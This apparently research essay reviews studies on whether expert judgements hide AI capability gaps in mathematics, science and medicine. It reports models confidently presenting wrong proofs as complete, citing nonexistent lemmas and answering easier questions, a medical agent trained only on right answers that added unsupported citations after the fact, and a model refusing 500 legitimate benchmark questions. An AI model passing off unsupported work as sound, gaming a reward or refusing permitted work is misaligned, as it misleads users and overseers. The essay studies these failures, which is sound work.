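The exam probably overstates how often experts are wrong, because its makers kept only questions that leading models failed. A question with a wrong official answer easily passes that test, since a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. If just 4% of the attempts had wrong official answers, and nearly all of those got through, they would make up about 22% of the 13,000. Training data can have the same problem. Lightman and colleagues deliberately collected solutions that scored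 well but disagreed with the answer key. If the key were wrong, they would be collecting correct solutions and treating them as convincing mistakes.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most thorough correction so far. It accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. Some of the corrected questions had faults only in their notation or worked solutions. On questions whose wording or official answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, so the original exam had marked many good answers wrong. Models helped find and repair the faults, which may have tilted the corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

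Two expert teams worked independently on each correction, and further experts settled the result. Paying for expert review can evidently fix many of these errors, but 689 questions remained uncertain. Some needed rarer expertise, and others were in subjects where correctness is harder to establish.

### Disagreement between labellers

Labellers disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers. Two labellers made the same choice (one answer, the other, or neither) for 59% of pairs. When they scored each answer separately, their scores implied the same choice for 54%. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are more reliable than scores, though this supposed advantage is partly why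 comparisons are popular. A labeller's scores matched the same labeller's comparisons only 60% of the time. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so defining it might have raised all these figures.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't record a preference. One person in their data rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a set of ratings of how harmful prompts were, they found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time.

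These errors did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve the reward model. They expect people to have steadier preferences when one answer is clearly better, so judgements of a calculation are probably more stable than judgements of harm.

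Experts' judgements can also change over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine computing experts who had scored business proposals based on patents. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been very few repeated scores.

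The same study raises a problem for rubrics, which depend on experts being able to say what they look for. Lin and colleagues edited a small Llama model to predict each expert's scores, first using the expert's professional background and then adding the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been explaining their decisions in hindsight. On average, the edited models predicted 36% of technical validity scores exactly, compared with 4% of innovativeness scores, which suggests that the problem is smaller when experts judge whether something would work.

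Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's preferences can be put into words, using 317 million real judgements such as votes, prizes and acceptances. They predicted the judgements in three ways:

- with programs that check a text automatically;
- with those programs plus written criteria that a language model applies;
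- with a model trained directly on the texts and judgements, which can also learn patterns that nobody has described.

The trained model predicts some preferences that the programs and written criteria miss, and these are the ones people share but have not managed to state. Programs and criteria together captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in mathematics, code, law and journalism, and 61–85% in peer review, creative writing and humour. The unstated part was still 8–26% in individual mathematics tasks, and programs alone captured less than programs and criteria together in every field, including mathematics.

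The mathematical judgements included answers accepted on a question-and-answer site and contributions accepted by a library of formal mathematics. They record what mathematicians valued, which only partly overlaps with correctness. Human annotators linked the unstated part of these judgements to novelty, surprise and clear writing, so it may be partly a trained sense of what makes a good proof and partly polish. Both would be missing from a rubric, but a reward model trained on the experts' choices would learn them.

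When experts disagree because of haste or carelessness, a developer can pay for more labels and average them. More labels cannot produce a single right answer when experts apply different but reasonable standards. The worst case for hidden capability gaps is when experts agree but are wrong.

### Errors that people don't make

First Proof's first batch of problems, in early 2026, gave mathematicians many AI proofs to read. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimates in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models solved about eight of the ten problems, but they also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The models would overstate published results they cited or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Litt contrasted this with students, whose errors are unintentional.

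Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician on the First Proof team, said it was tempting to think nobody who understood the vocabulary could make such mistakes. This points to why the errors are hard to see. Referees don't have time to verify every line of every paper, so they rely on signs of competence. Someone who uses advanced terms correctly has usually mastered the basics, and someone who cites a theorem has usually read it. Referees learned these shortcuts from human proofs, but a model can show all the same signs and still get something elementary wrong.

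The referees of the second batch also noticed that some answers had plenty of citations for routine steps but less detail at the hardest points, according to Nikhil Srivastava, one of the project's editors. A human author would more often do the reverse, because readers want the hard step explained.

These are mathematicians' impressions, based on errors that somebody found, so they don't establish how many errors referees miss. Referees can presumably learn the new patterns, for example by going straight to the step with the least detail, so this problem should shrink with experience as long as the patterns stay the same. But models change every few months, and training against referees' judgements would reward any new kind of error that referees had not yet learned to notice. Extra money would do more good if it paid for a different kind of check, such as a formal proof that a computer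 can verify, than if it paid for more referees with the same habits.

### Why shared errors matter more than random ones

Suppose experts review 100 wrong answers. In 80 of them the error is ordinary, and each expert has a 70% chance of noticing it, independently of the other experts. No expert notices the errors in the remaining 20. The developer rejects an answer if a majority of the experts object to it.

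| Experts per answer | Ordinary errors missed | Shared blind spots missed | Blind spots as a share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 45% |
| 5 | 13 | 20 | 61% |
| 25 | 1.4 | 20 | 93% |

Going from one expert to 25 cuts the number of misses from 44 to about 21, at 25 times the cost. Nearly all the remaining misses are 20 wrong answers that all 25 experts approve, so a developer who measured quality by how well the experts agreed would find the labels excellent.

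Random misses by experts make a reward model's estimates less precise but don't favour any particular kind of wrong answer, whereas a shared blind spot does. If experts prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, and more such labels only make its estimate of that preference more precise. Training the language model on these scores then makes this kind of error more common than it was in the answers the experts first saw.

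A developer could instead reject an answer if any expert objects. The lone specialist who knows the old paper could then not be outvoted, and five experts would catch 99.8% of the ordinary errors. But one mistaken objection would be enough to reject a correct answer, and the 20 errors that nobody notices would still get through.

### Help from model-written critiques

A second model, called a critic, can help experts find errors by pointing out the steps in an answer that look wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and the critic flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It then flags 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones. An expert who had ten minutes for each of the 1,000 answers can now spend about 77 minutes on each of the 130 flagged ones. However, nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are right, and the expert never checks the 15 wrong answers that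 the critic missed.

False alarms occur at about this rate in practice. In *ACT as Human* (2025), models checked labels for images and short texts, and raised false alarms on 5–15% of each dataset. This was better than choosing labels to recheck at random. On about 50,000 images, GPT-4o raised 2,805 false alarms when it criticised its own labels, compared with 4,866 from random checking. Most of these tasks needed no special training, so the figures are weak evidence about proofs or diagnoses.

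An expert must also be able to tell a good critique from a bad one. *EduPanel* (2026) tested something similar by asking experts to review an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. But noticing a problem seldom led them to change their own ratings. They revised 21% of them where the AI judge was wrong and 17% where it was right. Preference training uses the recorded rating, so an error that an expert notices but doesn't act on harms training as much as one the expert misses.

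Several different critics together can find many more errors than one alone. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and pooling the systems' reports would also pool their false alarms.

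All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The *EduPanel* experts also caught fewer of the planted errors when the AI judge had overlooked something (40%) than when it had reported something that wasn't there (51%). If this pattern extends to mathematics, critics will help least with proofs that lack detail at the hardest step. First Proof's referees found some of the AI answers thin at that step.

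## Whether the gaps persist in mathematics

Mathematics is the easiest specialised field in which to see whether weaknesses survive further training, because experts have graded models' full proofs several times since early 2025. In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues tested leading models on the new problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Proof or Bluff?* reports that the models scored under 5%, or about 2 points out of 42. They presented their solutions as complete, so a reader who couldn't check the proofs had no warning that nearly all of them were wrong. This fits the view that training hides weaknesses, but nobody compared the models with versions from before tuning.

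The gap closed quickly. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. This was a different contest and a different model, but the improvement is far too large for those differences to explain much of it. By July, developers had a way to supply whatever the models lacked in March.

### From olympiads to research

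Olympiad problems have short solutions that use school-level methods. The First Proof project has tested AI systems three times on problems from mathematicians' current research.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Blind refereeing, one overall verdict | Blind refereeing, three separate scores |
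| Problems solved by at least one system | About 8 (one mathematician's estimate) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In February the organisers published ten problems, withheld the proofs, and gave anyone a week to solve them. They also tested public models on the problems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to The Sociable, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct.

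Companies' unreleased models did better. OpenAI entered one, and for some problems its staff picked the best of several attempts. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts thought at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct, but a sixth that had looked correct turned out to be wrong. Daniel Litt estimated that models solved about eight problems, presumably counting everyone's attempts together.

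Nobody formally refereed the February solutions, and Harvard FAS reports that some were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much mathematicians had helped the models. The organisers' own result, two correct out of ten, is therefore the best guide to what an ordinary user would have got at the time, which was a proof that always looked complete but was usually wrong.

### Thirty-nine refereed solutions

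*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more careful test of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. A harness is software that splits a problem into steps, calls a model many times and checks the work. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. A technical fault lost one solution, and the referees received the other 39 with animal names in place of the systems' names.

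A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. A correct, comprehensible solution passed however badly it was written, but a well-written wrong one might still have passed if the referees overlooked the error.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives its score as six or seven, because some answers were close to the boundary between minor and major revisions. No system made substantial progress on one problem, in metric geometry, though ProofCouncil spent $951 on it.

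The organisers had chosen problems that several other leading models failed to solve within 30 minutes, so the failure rate is weak evidence about typical research questions. A more useful finding is that the systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting the published proof of a related result, and one reused that proof's terminology and labels without citing it. But one solution to a different problem took a new approach that impressed the referees.

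Abouzaid and colleagues report that the referees found too little detail at the hardest steps, where some solutions justified a key claim only by "standard arguments". Others cited papers that didn't contain the result they needed. One solution to a probability problem depended on a lemma that it attributed to the literature. The referees could not find the lemma there, and they constructed a counterexample to it. All three recommended rejection. A reader without their expertise would have seen an ordinary proof with a citation at the crucial point.

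Some failures were openly acknowledged, as when one system described its attempt at the Möbius problem as only partial. Prompts, as well as tuning, could lead a system to present an incomplete proof as complete. OpenAI supplied a prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that told it to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which leaves little room for admitting failure.

### The errors that remained

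In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (June 2026), Banerjee and Bhattacharjee sorted the errors that mathematicians had described after the February test into four kinds.

| Failure | Example from February | Would checking citations reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Answers cited lemmas that do not exist | Yes |
| Smuggled premise | An answer called a false claim "a fundamental result" and reasoned correctly from it to a wrong conclusion | No |
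| Silently changed problem | An answer solved an easier, known version of the question | No |
| Missing global argument | An answer smoothed a surface near each corner but never checked that the smoothed pieces fitted together | No |

To see how common the first two were, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and older model, write eight proofs for three of the February problems. None was correct. They found no confirmed case of a fabricated citation, but every proof depended on at least one substantial claim it didn't justify.

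The researchers then tried to detect these claims automatically. A program searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a second model judged whether each one covered a real gap. This caught four of the eight proofs without a confirmed false alarm. The other four typically applied a real theorem or method in a setting where it no longer holds, and no phrase signalled the error. The sample is very small, and the results were checked against the researchers' own reading of the proofs. Still, the missed cases suggest that training a model to sound less assured would expose only some of its errors, because the others involve an unmet condition that the proof never mentions.

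June's referees saw both smuggled premises and unsupported citations in stronger models, so these weaknesses had lasted at least until then. They may persist partly because models don't catch such errors in their own work. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), copies of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 831 claims they had produced while working on the June problems and rejected 3. A fresh copy then reviewed 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, and one problem no longer counted as solved. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than one in ten.

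The same team later recorded a system's solution to the metric geometry problem that no system had solved in June. Only a model has marked that proof correct, and the human solution had been public for months, although the system could not search the web. The result is therefore weak evidence that the gap has closed.

### Right more often than well written

For the October test, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) asked referees to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Jiang and colleagues explain that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or above counting as correct. Declining a problem scored zero, which was better than submitting a proof that referees would mark below zero.

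| System | Main model | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with help from Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (from Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every solution Humanize submitted contained major errors, and the referees judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The open-weight system thus still had the gaps of early 2026 after the best closed systems had mostly overcome them.

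Siege submitted solutions to five of the ten problems, and three were correct. Other systems solved all five of the problems it declined, so these were real weaknesses. But a user would have known about them immediately because Siege gave no solution, however persuasive its other answers were.

Three of the systems relied on GPT-6 Astra, yet they scored 4, 7 and 9, so a low score may reflect a poor harness rather than a missing ability. MerLean's six failures don't show that GPT-6 Astra had a capability gap on those problems.

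First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June, at much lower cost. The test has only ten problems, so a system with a 60% chance of solving each one on both occasions would gain two or more by luck about a quarter of the time. But the upward trend is clear, because both systems improved, the permitted proofs were longer, and models had failed almost completely on olympiad problems 19 months earlier.

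The separate scores produced the most important result for the hiding view, which is that the best systems' solutions were more often right than well written. ProofCouncil got nine problems right, but about a third of its solutions had a negative average score for exposition, and only seven had adequate citations. GPT-6 Astra got seven right and cited the literature adequately in four. If anything, the comparison favours the writing, because a solution needed a score of 0.5 to count as correct but counted as badly written only if its exposition score fell below zero.

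Training that mainly taught models to please readers would be more likely to produce clear, well-organised papers with wrong proofs. People described the results of March 2025 and February 2026 in roughly those terms. By October the leading systems had become much better at getting proofs right, which is supposed to be the hard part to improve, but their presentation still annoyed referees. Wen and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when they trained a model on true correctness, and its answers improved while its arguments stayed unconvincing. Verifiable rewards may have produced the same imbalance in the leading systems.

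The result doesn't show that the remaining errors are easy to see. The exposition scores combine correct and incorrect solutions, and what a specialist considers good exposition differs from the polish that impresses an outsider. Nobody has measured the referees' false positive rate.

None of these tests isolates the effect of preference tuning. The organisers tested finished systems, not the same model before and after preference tuning, and the developers had also changed the pretraining, the automatic rewards and the amount of computation spent on each answer. The series shows that many gaps in mathematics closed as the systems were developed and that a smaller number persisted. It can't show whether experts' preferences helped to close gaps or to hide those that remained.

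### What a machine-checked proof settles

A machine-checked proof doesn't depend on the judgement of referees, who can be wrong. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the user writes the theorem and the proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier result.

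Lean's kernel ignores tone, layout and the author's reputation. Code that relies on a "standard argument" has to include that argument or link to a proof of it. Three of the failures in Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's taxonomy would therefore stop a formal proof: an invented lemma isn't there to cite, a smuggled premise has no proof, and the pieces of an argument have to fit together for Lean to accept the proof. Only a silently changed problem could get through, because Lean checks the theorem as written in the code, which may not be the one people had in mind.

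Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the code defines a "prime" as any whole number above zero, the theorem is trivially true (10 is 1 plus 9), and Lean will accept the proof. The proof is valid but has nothing to do with primes. People still have to read the definitions, though that is much less work than reading the proof.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) show how to guard against such tricks. They wrote or selected a Lean statement for each of 68 difficult open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, checked that the newly written statements were faithful to the original questions. A program called Comparator then accepted a model's proof only if it used the identical statement and definitions and no extra axioms.

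With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. These gaps are large but visible, because a persuasive but failed proof gets no partial credit, and neither the developer nor the user can mistake a rejected proof for an accepted one. The test may overstate the gaps, since a model sometimes finds a correct argument but can't translate it into Lean, especially when Lean's library lacks the background results.

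A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. When a model translates a written proof into Lean, it may repair a faulty step or replace the argument altogether. The formal theorem is still proved, but the prose can contain errors that Lean did not check. Someone who reads only the paper must therefore check the argument as a referee would.

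### Hundreds of papers and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The release covers roughly 9% of the about 4,000 problems the model had worked on, and outsiders could not inspect the rest. This selective publication, rather than persuasive writing, conceals most of the model's failures.

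Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the three withdrawn papers shared a sign error and that none had Lean code. People probably hadn't read the rest of the 722 papers carefully, so the low withdrawal rate may not mean a low error rate. A blogger quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) found most or all of the papers hard to read even for experts.

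Errors can also spread from one paper to another. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. A mistake in either result would undermine the proof, even if every step in its 62 pages is sound.

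The Lean code that comes with a paper does not always check the paper's main theorem. In a passage that theHigherGeometer quotes, Buzzard says that about 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with code, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proposes a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees "Lean code included" could easily assume that a computer has checked the main result, and so find the paper more convincing than they should.

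The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, received much closer scrutiny. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release consisted of Lean code and a four-page note, without a paper. The code runs to about 17 million lines.

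Eight days earlier, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) describes how the Lean community answered them within a day:

- The code used a statement of the hypothesis that already existed in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where Lean experts and number theorists had reviewed it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained identical proof files.
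- Volunteers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved that statement and not a subtly altered one.
- Several independently written kernels checked the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes, in case the official kernel had a bug. One of them took about 28 minutes.

The last check mattered because developers had recently found and fixed a flaw in the official kernel that could have let a false proof through. An error would now have to go undetected by several separately written programs. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the community's announcement that it has "full confidence" in the proof.

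Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean accepts it is still basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results, but says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them himself. His point is fair, since hardly anyone who accepts the Riemann proof has followed it. But relying on Lean differs from relying on an expert's verdict on a persuasive paper, because anyone with enough memory and disk space can repeat the check, and better writing doesn't improve a proof's chance of passing.

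The proof is also an extreme case of October's imbalance between correctness and exposition. According to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese science news report, Alpöge and Claude also produced a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but at more than 250,000 pages they judged it too long to publish.

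## Whether the gaps persist in the sciences and medicine

A proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but no program can confirm that a proposed chemical synthesis will work. A chemist has to run the reaction, which may take weeks, and a clinical trial takes years. Some medical questions can never be answered with certainty, because no one can observe how a patient who took one drug would have responded to another instead. In these fields, an expert's opinion is often the only assessment available in time to be used for training.

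Some scientific work, such as a calculation with a known result, can be checked automatically. A question about an experiment can also have an answer key, but someone must first do the experiment and interpret it correctly. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam show how easily such a key can be wrong.

### Conclusions from laboratory data

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can draw sound conclusions from experimental evidence. Its 1,116 questions cover chemistry, biology and materials science. Scientists and doctoral students wrote them from published papers and their own experiments, and at least two experts checked each one. A typical question shows spectra, gel images or microscope pictures and asks what follows from them.

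Gemini 4 Argon scored highest of the 28 models, at 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 53.7%. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, scored 48.7% and 41.3%, so the gap is closing, though GPT-5.5 may have run at a lower effort setting. Four models specialised in science averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for the general-purpose ones. The specialised models also differ in size and training, so this doesn't show that specialisation lowers scores, but specialisation hasn't been enough to close the gap.

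Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.6% because it refused 500 questions and Han and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, although a refusal is at least a failure that users can see. It got about 56% of the other 616 questions right.

To find out why models failed, the researchers had two language models sort 19,595 wrong answers by main cause, and experts reviewed every label. The counts below are approximate because they are the published percentages multiplied by each model's total number of wrong answers.

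| Main cause of the error | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | How a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading a value or detail in an image | 208 | 123 | Measure the image again |
| Relying on familiar knowledge instead of the image | 103 | 115 | Study the image without assuming the usual explanation |
| Failing to combine the evidence consistently | 121 | 126 | Look for contradictions and check every panel |
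| Concluding more than the data support | 107 | 128 | Ask which other explanations fit the data |
| Other | 34 | 25 | Varies |
| All wrong answers | 573 | 517 | |

The last column is an inference from the kinds of error, since Han and colleagues did not test what readers notice. Anyone with the image and a ruler can catch a misread value, and a careful reader can spot a contradiction without knowing much chemistry. Errors from the other two main causes are harder to notice in fluent writing. When a model falls back on familiar knowledge, it gives the textbook explanation, which an expert also expects to see. When it overstates a conclusion, the data usually do support a weaker claim. For example, a gel might show that cells contain less of a protein after drug treatment. An answer could say that the drug switches off the protein's gene, although the cells might instead be breaking the protein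 down faster.

Those two causes account for 47% of GPT-6 Astra's errors, up from 37% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nearly all of the improvement between the models came from reading images more accurately. The larger share doesn't mean that the newer model overreaches more often, because each wrong answer has only one main cause. When a model stops misreading an image, it may still draw too strong a conclusion from it, and the error then counts as overreach. But the remaining errors are probably harder to spot on average, even if no single answer has become more persuasive.

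Web search and a code interpreter made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's overall accuracy. With these tools, 53 of its wrong answers became right and 52 of its right answers became wrong. Across the 11 models that had tools, right answers most often became wrong because the model gave outside information too much weight relative to the experiment in the question.

Han and colleagues also repeated the questions without the images. GPT-6 Astra said that the image was missing and withheld an answer in 48.0% of cases, compared with 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon still got 31.4% right from clues in the text and general knowledge, but on about 68% of questions it was wrong and didn't withhold an answer because of the missing image, compared with about 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The instructions asked for an answer, so the test is a little unfair to models that complied.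 Even so, two models with almost the same score can differ greatly in how visible their failures are.

### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studies which errors experts notice in a model's answers. Two experts wrote 68 questions about their own papers and criticised the model's answers, which they were unusually well placed to judge. From these criticisms, the team developed a scheme of 20 error patterns in seven categories, including incorrect answers, incomplete answers and failures to combine several papers.

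Ten more scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then read answers about their own papers. They commented freely before going through a checklist based on the scheme.

| Error | Scientists who noticed it unaided | Further scientists who noticed it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Superfluous content | 8 | 1 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
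| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

Only one scientist noticed invented citation details unaided, and that was because the answer got the scientist's own name wrong. The others missed false journal names, dates or page numbers for work they knew well. They could recognise these errors but didn't think to look for them. A labeller who knows the work less well would presumably miss more.

The team found that tangential background or speculation in some of the wrong answers obscured the central error and made the answers harder to verify. A related problem was answering a different question from the one asked. When one scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, the answer described their properties and uses. Most of its statements were true, so checking them one by one would not have revealed the failure.

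Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B, which is now old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The findings about the scientists are more likely to remain true. However, they can't show whether preference tuning made the errors harder to find, because only one version of the model was tested.

### A medical model whose average improved

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) compared versions of a model before and after further training. They built a medical agent from a 7-billion-parameter model. The agent searches clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts, then writes a summary of the evidence with citations and gives an answer.

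The researchers first trained the agent on a stronger model's examples, which they had filtered for correct answers and properly supported claims. They then trained one version with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with cited evidence that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

A developer could easily have missed this. GPT-5.5 scored the agent's responses from 0 to 5 on five qualities, and the headline score was the average of those five scores.

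| Quality | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for right answers | Reward for right answers and supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | 4.18 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Avoiding overclaims | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |

When only right answers were rewarded, factual support fell by 0.43, but gains elsewhere raised the average by 0.23. GPT-5.5 detected the decline, but the averaging concealed it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, the wrong answers themselves became more convincing.

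The agent had apparently learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. When Chen and colleagues replaced the evidence it retrieved with irrelevant text, the agent's accuracy fell by only 5 points. A doctor who checks such an answer could see the right drug recommended for a reason the cited trial doesn't support, and might then expect too much of the drug.

The training rewarded the agent for matching a known answer and used no human preferences, so polish couldn't have influenced the reward. Training without preference tuning can therefore also hide a weakness. If a reward leaves out some quality, that quality can deteriorate, and an average that includes better-rewarded qualities can then hide the decline.

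Chen and colleagues repaired the fault by giving credit for a right answer only if every claim had adequate support from its own citations. Leaving out two small terms, the new reward was

(1 if the answer is right and every claim has support, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × F

F is the average support for the claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it becomes −0.5 if support for any claim falls below a minimum. A right answer whose claims average 0.9 scores 1.45. One unsupported claim lowers that to −0.25, below the 0.45 for a wrong answer whose claims average 0.9. With this reward, the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%.

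The reward thus caused the unsupported claims, and the model was capable of avoiding them. The same pattern appeared in a model with 14 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it holds for the largest models. The repair also requires access to the evidence. A program can estimate whether a cited abstract supports a sentence, but not whether the study behind the abstract was sound.

### Research without an answer key

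Most scientific research starts without a list of possible answers or even a settled method. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 56 projects that 42 physicists adapted from their own research. An agent gets a short brief, like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has to review the literature, choose a method, carry out the work and write a paper.

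A paper passes only if the agent's numerical results agree with reference values and the paper meets every requirement that the physicist considers essential. Only papers that pass receive a score for quality. Good writing can't make up for a wrong result, so this scoring avoids the problem with the medical agent's average.

Each of the 22 models attempted every project three times, and some ran at more than one effort setting. No model at any setting passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. Physicists who read GPT-6 Astra's attempts concluded that the main weaknesses of the leading agents were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, more than gaps in knowledge or mistakes in carrying out the work. Weak reasoning and intuition could be hard to see in a finished manuscript, because an agent may use the right concepts, run its code correctly and still choose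 an approximation that an experienced physicist would distrust.

Models do far better on physics questions with fixed answers. Experts regraded six sets of such questions for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), which reports that models score close to the maximum on the leading tests once faulty questions and grading are corrected. An older result shows a similar contrast in physics, chemistry and biology. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that combines olympiad questions with open-ended research problems in these subjects. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, its leading model in December 2025, scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research problems.

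### Whether the difference is growing

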